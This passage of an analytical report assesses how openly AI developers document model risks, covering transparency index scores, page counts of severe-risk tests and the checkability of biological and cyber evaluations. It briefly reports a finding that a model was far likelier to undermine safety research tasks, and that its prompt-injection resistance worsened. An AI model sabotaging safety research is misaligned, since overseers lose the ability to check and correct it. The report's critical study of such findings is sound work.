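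Even those six points come mostly from a few companies. Wan and colleagues list falls of 2 points for Amazon, 5 for Anthropic, 6 for Google, 14 for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points on this list, or 71%. AI21 Labs, which is not on the list, also fell, by less than ten points. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. The seven companies other than Meta and Mistral gained about two points on average, under mostly stricter rules.

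That calculation includes IBM and Writer, which don't make frontier models. The scores of all four frontier developers in both editions fell, by a total of 54 points. The case that the leading companies have become more secretive is therefore somewhat stronger than the average for all nine suggests.

Some of the losses may come from how the researchers gathered information. In 2024 every company wrote its own report for the index. In 2025 Anthropic and Mistral did not, so the researchers searched for the answers with help from an AI agent. Across the 13 companies, those that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others 25. Part of this gap reflects real secrecy. The self-reporting companies also did better, with 4.6 points to the others' 3.5, on six indicators that depend on something a company must already have made public, such as open weights or a change log. But self-reporting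 helps most with data and computing, where outsiders have little to find. Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports in both years, so the change in method can't explain why their scores fell.

The drop in company participation was itself a loss of public information. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies Stanford CRFM contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024 and 30% in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy. The 2024 reports had made new information public on nearly 17 indicators per company on average.

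For the 2024 edition, Meta's answers drew on its 2023 technical report for Llama 2, and OpenAI's drew on the 2023 GPT-4 card. A fall between the two editions therefore covers about two years of change in these companies' documents, and some of it may have happened before 2025. The study of social-impact reporting found an earlier fall at Meta, whose reporting on bias had mostly dropped by April 2024.

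### The ten indicators on risk and protection

Ten of the 100 indicators deal directly with a model's risks and the protections against them. Five cover whether the company lists the risks it considered, publishes its risk evaluations at release, makes them reproducible, and names the outsiders who tested the model before release or under contract. The other five cover the protections, including how well they work and how the company prevents theft of the model.

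| Company | Total in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Risk (out of 5) | Protections (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | 5 | 4 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | 2 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Fell by less than 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | −6 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | 1 | 0 |
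| Alibaba | 26 | New | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | New | 0 | 0 |

The companies averaged 32% on risk and 37% on protections, a little below their average total score. OpenAI did much better on these ten indicators than on the whole index. It tied with Anthropic for second place on them, behind IBM, although its total score was less than half of Writer's. OpenAI lost most of its points elsewhere, scoring at most 3 out of 34 on data, computing and the other inputs to its model.

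Google, Meta and xAI did worse on the ten indicators than on the whole index. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI got the point for evaluating risks before release and publishing the results at release, the indicator closest to the complaints of spring 2025. The scores are consistent with the individual cases.

These scores can't show a decline since 2024 because the 2024 edition has no equivalent score. The researchers created the new risk group by merging the old indicators on risks, limitations and trustworthiness and adding two on outside testing. Among frontier developers, the index suggests a fall in this area only for Meta. It lost 13 of its 29 points in the part of the index about the model itself, which includes risks and protections as well as capabilities and release.

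A company can also get a point on risk without testing for severe dangers. IBM's risk evaluation consists of seven scores, for things like violence, discrimination and leaks of personal information, on a small model from a family that cost about $10 million to build. That is reasonable for such a model, and it earned IBM full marks. Anthropic got three points out of five, although its card for Claude Opus 4 has 36 pages on severe-risk tests. The index reflects whether a company published the required kind of information, but barely reflects how much.

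### Facts that companies stopped publishing

The best evidence of decline in the index comes from specific facts that companies stopped disclosing, rather than from averages. Wan and colleagues found these by comparing companies' answers over time. AI21 Labs had disclosed the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens, and the computing and energy it used, but disclosed none of this for its newer model. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta had reported using 16,000 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use without the number of chips.

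These facts are not safety results, but they are useful for oversight because California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it. The companies have commercial reasons for withholding them. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that figures for computing, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models, but that argument doesn't apply to most safety results.

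Two of the missing items do concern safety. In its Llama 2 report, Meta listed the kinds of request it treated as risky: criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. It published no such list for Llama 4. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI explained that it enforced its usage rules with automated classifiers and human reviewers, and responded to violations with warnings, suspensions or bans. The o3 card has little on enforcement beyond the model's ability to refuse to use the image generator. OpenAI may have moved some of this material elsewhere, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits it with regular reports on malicious uses it has disrupted.

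More companies, however, described how they protect model weights from theft. An earlier study of the White House commitments found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies had described their measures. Wan and colleagues think their own questions prompted some of these disclosures.

Companies still disclose especially little about who uses their models and with what effects. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, reviewed public reporting by 13 organisations in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). It calls progress uneven and warns that companies increasingly share information in private, which would fit the growth in confidential government filings.

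### Pages on severe-risk tests

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute took a more direct approach, counting how many pages of each developer's release report covered severe-risk tests. Its later tables give page counts for each type of test but no total, though the total is easy to work out.

In the table below, the figures for the first half of 2025 are the Future of Life Institute's own. The later figures count every page the Institute lists for tests on weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, counting shared pages once. They leave out separate sections on deception and misalignment. Delays are measured from the model's public release to its severe-risk results.

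| Developer | 2024 | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | In the July 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No page count or delay | Claude Opus 4: 36 pages, same day | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 38 pages, same day | Claude Opus 4.7: 34 pages |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: no page count, card at least several weeks late | o3: 16 pages, same day | GPT-5: 21 pages, same day | GPT-5.5: 17 pages |
| Google | No page count or delay | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8 pages, 34 days late | Gemini 3 Pro: 9 pages in a separate report, at most 12 days late | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 1 page, plus the report on Gemini 3 Pro |
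| Meta | No page count or delay | Llama 4: 1 page, same day | Llama 4 still the model assessed | Muse Spark: 56 pages |
| xAI | No page count or delay | Grok 3: no report | Grok 4: 2 pages, 8 to 42 days late | Grok 4.1: 2 pages |

The 2024 column is nearly empty, so these counts can't show whether the public got more or less information in 2025 than in 2024. During 2025, the amount held steady or rose for every developer that released a new flagship. The increases at Anthropic and Google are only one or two pages, too small to mean much. Most of the growth in Anthropic's card between May and September came from material outside these tests.

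The differences between companies are much larger than the changes over time. In the first half of 2025, the five developers published 61 pages on severe-risk tests for these models, and Anthropic wrote 36 of them. The average of about 12 pages doesn't represent any of the five, and it obscures the fact that Meta published only one page on Llama 4.

By mid-2026 Meta had gone from last to first in page count. Part of its lead comes from format, because its 56 pages include a long chapter on loss of control that combines tests of AI research with tests for misalignment, while Anthropic puts its misalignment tests in a separate part of the card. Including that 29-page alignment assessment raises the total for Claude Opus 4 from 36 pages to 65.

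Page counts depend even more on which outlets are included. Counting only cards misses documentation that has moved elsewhere, such as Google's 45-page paper on stealth and situational awareness, which the July table also mentions. Adding it would take Gemini 2.5 Pro from 8 pages to 53, more than Claude Opus 4's card has on severe-risk tests. But the paper covers one type of risk in great detail and doesn't cover weapons or cyberattacks, so the combined count would make Google's coverage look far more even than it was.

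Google's entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro has a related problem. The model's own card has one page on severe risks, and the Institute took the other nine from the report on Gemini 3 Pro. The methods may well be the same, but those nine pages describe tests of an older model, and counting them again for each new version would inflate the total.

The Future of Life Institute also publishes letter grades from a panel of outside experts, and these show no common trend either. Grades for information sharing rose for Google (C to B−) and Meta (D− to D+) between the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and the July 2026 edition. They fell for Anthropic (A− to B+), OpenAI (B to B−) and xAI (C to D). The grades also reflect lobbying and voluntary agreements, and the panel's membership changed, so a small change in grade doesn't mean that a company published more or less.

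### What more frequent releases do to the totals

Both counts cover one model per company at a time, so neither measures the share of all releases that had a report on time. That share can fall while the total number of pages rises.

Suppose a developer releases two models in a year, each with a 40-page card at launch, for a total of 80 pages. The next year it releases six models. Two get 50-page cards at launch, one gets a ten-page addendum at launch, one gets a 30-page card a month late, and two get nothing. The yearly total rises 75% to 140 pages, but only half the models have a report on time, and the average per model falls from 40 pages to about 23.

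A researcher interested in what AI can do would be better off in the second year, because there is more to read about the strongest models. A business choosing among the six models would find no report for two of them. Critics and companies can both be right about such a year if they count different things.

OpenAI's 2025 looked somewhat like this. Its o3 and GPT-5 cards came out on launch day and together had 37 pages on severe-risk tests. But if Deep Research and GPT-4.1 are included, OpenAI was on time with only two of four releases. The true share for the year is probably different, since the company made other releases and documented several of them in addenda. Measuring punctuality properly would require a full list of each developer's releases in 2024 and 2025 with the date of every report, which no one has published.

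A missing report also matters less when a model differs little from one that already has a card. A ten-page addendum may cover everything new about a minor update. Counting every release equally would penalize a company for making small, frequent changes, and might encourage it to combine them into fewer releases or release them under an existing model's name.

For major models, though, frequent releases make late reports more harmful. If Google had replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro after 90 days, the 34-day wait for severe-risk results would have taken up more than a third of the model's time as flagship, instead of a seventh. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of how long evidence about a model takes to appear after its release, distinguishes a result's age in days from its "generational distance", or how many releases out of date it is. Two results that are both 200 days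 old may differ greatly in generational distance. The audit mentions seven model launches by six companies between 24 April and 16 July 2026, or about one every 12 days.

The counts also lag behind new releases. The Institute stopped collecting evidence for its December 2025 edition on 8 November. By the time the edition came out, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, xAI Grok 4.1, OpenAI GPT-5.1 and Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5, but the Institute still judged Google on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the July 2026 edition, it assessed xAI on Grok 4.1, although xAI had published a card for Grok 4.20 in April.

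## Whether readers could find, check and use the information

Anthropic's 148-page card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes no tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic prioritized biological risks and ran no chemical evaluations, either itself or through outsiders. A reader concerned about nerve agents would learn more from four pages of Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro.

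### Four parts of usefulness

A safety document is useful if readers can find it, it comes out in time to affect a decision, it describes its methods in enough detail for readers to check its claims, and it explains how the evidence supports the conclusion that the model is safe to release. A document can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

Google's full severe-risk report on Gemini 3 Pro is easy to find because the last page of the model card links to it. A correction about an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, is harder to find. Google at first could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the company's critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but later decided that it had not. The correction is on page 4 of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), where a business using Deep Think would have little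 reason to look.

OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card on release day, so a company could read it before signing a contract. Anthropic's pilot sabotage report came out 159 days after Claude Opus 4, too late for a company that signed at release.

The GPT-5 card also gives a good example of a test that readers can check. OpenAI used an automatic grader to find factual errors in the model's answers. People who independently assessed the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time, so readers know roughly how far to trust it. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons and did not publish an example. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers can't tell whether these questions test recall of facts or the ability to plan.

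Anthropic published its sabotage report late but linked the evidence to the conclusion well, stating each claim, giving the evidence for it and considering how the model could have faked that evidence. OpenAI did this much less well in its system card for o3. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed the card's four biology tests in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025). o3 did well on the first and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its High threshold, and did not explain why.

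### Uneven and scattered documents

For *AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025), Mamirov, Azmain and Wang studied how developers organise their documentation. They read the documents for Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, along with 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and counted 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. Most of the 947 names probably come from small developers on Hugging Face, so that count is weak evidence about OpenAI or Google.

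The researchers also built an automated system to score the public documentation for 50 models. It searches public sources for each topic, and three language models then vote on whether the coverage is detailed, superficial or absent. Safety tests and critical risks make up 45% of the score. Scoring all 50 cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

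xAI's high score is a reason for caution, since the company tied for last place in the Transparency Index. The Atlas can establish that a company wrote something about a subject, but not that its tests were any good. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting test results in a common format, warns that developers may treat a high completeness score as evidence of good testing.

### Could readers check the tests?

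Readers need more specific information to check a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which lists 28 things a report should include about a chemical or biological benchmark. Some are alternatives, such as human or automatic grading, so the effective number is 23. The list includes the number of questions, an example question, the exact version of the model, and the scores of human experts. STREAM is a standard for reporting, so a badly designed test could still fully meet it.

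Reed and two colleagues had all helped write the standard, and they applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report independently, and the three then settled disagreements together. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. For their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. If each company had copied the best practice of the other two, it could have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria.

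None of the three companies published an example question, fully described how it drew out the model's abilities, or specified what results would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the typical report was probably worse. In fairness to the companies, STREAM came out in August, after all three reports.

Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's chemical and biological scores only with earlier Gemini models' scores, so its chart shows steady progress and no obvious cause for alarm. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one test, on troubleshooting virology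 experiments.

The same virology test caused a different problem in OpenAI's o3 card, where readers would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better at virology than its predecessor, o1. OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer from several, and both models scored 59%. In the version that the test's makers recommend, the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and the recommendation came out only after the card.

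How testers run a model can affect its score even more than the choice of questions. Stein-Perlman notes that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. He also notes that Anthropic measured Claude 3.6 Sonnet at 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, while METR got 0.51 with the same model. Anthropic had cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman admits that he cherry-picked his examples, because companies publish too little about their methods for a systematic comparison. By the autumn, companies had begun to publish some of this information. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic reported how it had varied the computing available to Sonnet 4.5 in its cyber and weapons tests.

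Reports by outside evaluators have gaps too. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of evaluation reports, found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

### Results before and after safeguards

Readers also need to know whether the company tested a model with its safeguards on or off. Results without safeguards show how much harm the model could do if someone got around them, and results with safeguards show how hard it would be to get around them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the research group FAR.AI, reviewed the public documentation for seven models and systems and found that most companies reported only one kind of result. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported only results without safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

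To show why this matters, Bowen and colleagues tested four models. They measured each model's knowledge with harmless-looking chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Share of dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
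| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A reader who saw only the first column would think GPT-4o and o1 were equally risky. The second column alone would make o1 seem as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though o1 has far more knowledge and would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so the first column only approximates how the models would perform without them.

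Five of the seven systems in the review date from 2024. The review's page is dated July 2025 but still describes the Deep Research card as promised, though OpenAI had published it five months earlier. The review is therefore best read as evidence of where companies stood at the start of 2025, when Google and Anthropic were already leaving out half of what a reader needed.

### From test scores to the decision to release

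Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that the results OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published mostly did not support their conclusions about biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI, for example, argued that its models lacked dangerous cyber abilities partly on the grounds that they could not succeed often enough at professional-level hacking challenges. Deep Research had solved 70% of these, and OpenAI did not specify what score would have worried it. Anthropic called one set of simulated networks a key indicator of catastrophic cyber risk, then reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better on them than an earlier model.

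His criticism of the Claude 4 card seems to conflict with a later study. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether an outsider could follow the argument from test results to thresholds to the release decision. Samadi considers the Claude 4 card one of the stronger cases because Anthropic explains that it could not rule out dangerous weapons abilities in Opus 4 and therefore added protections.

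But the card covers two models, and the two critics emphasise different ones. For Opus 4, Anthropic only had to show that it could not rule out danger, and high scores are enough for that. For the smaller Sonnet 4, it had to show that the model was safe without the extra protections. Stein-Perlman's objection is strong for Sonnet 4, since Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests determined its conclusion.

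Reed and colleagues accept that such decisions take expert judgement and can't depend on one score. They suggest that companies publish in advance an indicative set of results that would raise their estimate of the risk. Companies could revise the set later.

This kind of explanation is becoming more necessary. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, and clearly exceeded human experts. A company can simply cite a low score to argue that a model is safe, but once every new model scores high, it has to explain why it still considers the model safe.

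The problem persisted in 2026. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because these depended on Anthropic's internal tools, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. Simula's researchers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. They thought Anthropic was better than either at comparing its models with competitors' and at disclosing whether test answers had leaked into the training data, though Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about such leaks.

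Simula's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic put bad news under reassuring headlines, and it saw a comparable pattern in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's card reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. It also reported that resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, had got worse. Simula knew about these results because they were in the card. A company that left them out would have escaped the criticism, so complaints about presentation can fall hardest on the developers that disclose the most.

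### Costs and gains of dispersal

Spreading information over many documents makes it harder to collect. Partnership on AI went through more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for its 2026 review, and still called the public data "scattered and incomplete". A single document can also be in several places. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is available as a PDF and as pages on OpenAI's main website and its Deployment Safety site. A reader who finds two of these has to compare them to learn whether their contents are the same.

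Silent or poorly marked edits are a more serious problem. In May 2025 Google updated its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview in place, renaming the model it had called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)" and using "Preview" for the new version. Two people citing the card a month apart could therefore correctly give different scores for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". A footnote explains the new names, but not why Google's promise of regular dangerous-capability reports disappeared. In April 2026, Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its safety framework without a press release, the only version released that way, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The company does list every version with its date on its Frontier safety page.

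A visible revision history is not hard to provide, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows. Its opening changelog, dated two days after publication, lists corrections as small as a wrong model name on a chart.

That card is also 319 pages long. Mowshowitz, who reviews the major cards as they come out, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he had to skip various things because of the length. Few customers or legislators will read more of it than he did. Samadi thinks a set of linked documents may be clearer than one long report, provided readers have a stable way to navigate them. The danger is that people will share the short card without the other documents and won't read the evidence.

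Separate documents have advantages, though. A company can update them when it learns something new. OpenAI's Deployment Safety site lists October 2026 updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, models it had already released. Google put its correction about Deep Think in a bad place, but under a rule that companies report only at launch, it would have had no occasion to publish one. A company can also use a separate report to make an argument that applies to several models. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers readers to the company's August 2026 risk report for why recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain, instead of repeating the whole discussion.

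### Looking up one model's biological risk

In late November 2025, a hospital security officer who wanted to know whether Gemini 3 Pro could help someone make a biological weapon would have had to combine information from three documents.

| Document | Where to find it | Length, and the part that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Google DeepMind's index of model cards | 8 pages; one row of a table on the last page |
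| Frontier Safety Framework report | A link below that table | 25 pages; the reasoning about thresholds on page 4 and the evidence on pages 5–8 |
| Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | A link above the same table | The section that defines the critical levels |

The first document states Google's conclusion that the model had not reached the critical level. Google found that the model provides accurate and occasionally actionable information on these weapons, but generally not enough new or complete detail to significantly help attackers with low to medium resources. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* explains what a critical level is, although the report repeats the definition of this one. The officer could therefore get the main answer in a minute and the case for it from about five more pages.

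Checking the case is harder. Google DeepMind describes open-ended questions and expert attempts to extract dangerous help, but gives no scores for either. It credits the outside tests to "third party evaluator(s)", so the officer could not even tell how many evaluators there were. It also considered early results from a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. It names the laboratory that ran the trial but does not report the results, and the trial used an older Gemini model.

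For GPT-5.1, released six days before Gemini 3 Pro, the officer would have found less in the new document. In its four-page addendum, OpenAI covers biological risk in one sentence, stating that it continued to treat the model as High risk and to apply the corresponding safeguards. The addendum contains no biology results, so the officer would have to open the GPT-5 card, which describes tests of the older model. The lack of new results matters less when a company already assumes the risk is high, because it then needs only evidence that its safeguards still work, not new tests to justify them.

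Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Deep Think or better on multiple-choice biology tests, but only Deep Think had reached Google's early-warning threshold for these weapons. Part of the reason is that Google revised its framework between the two releases to give more weight to expected real-world harm and less to capability alone. That may well be a better measure, since answering questions correctly is not the same as making a weapon. But an officer who read only the table in the model card would not know that the measure had changed.
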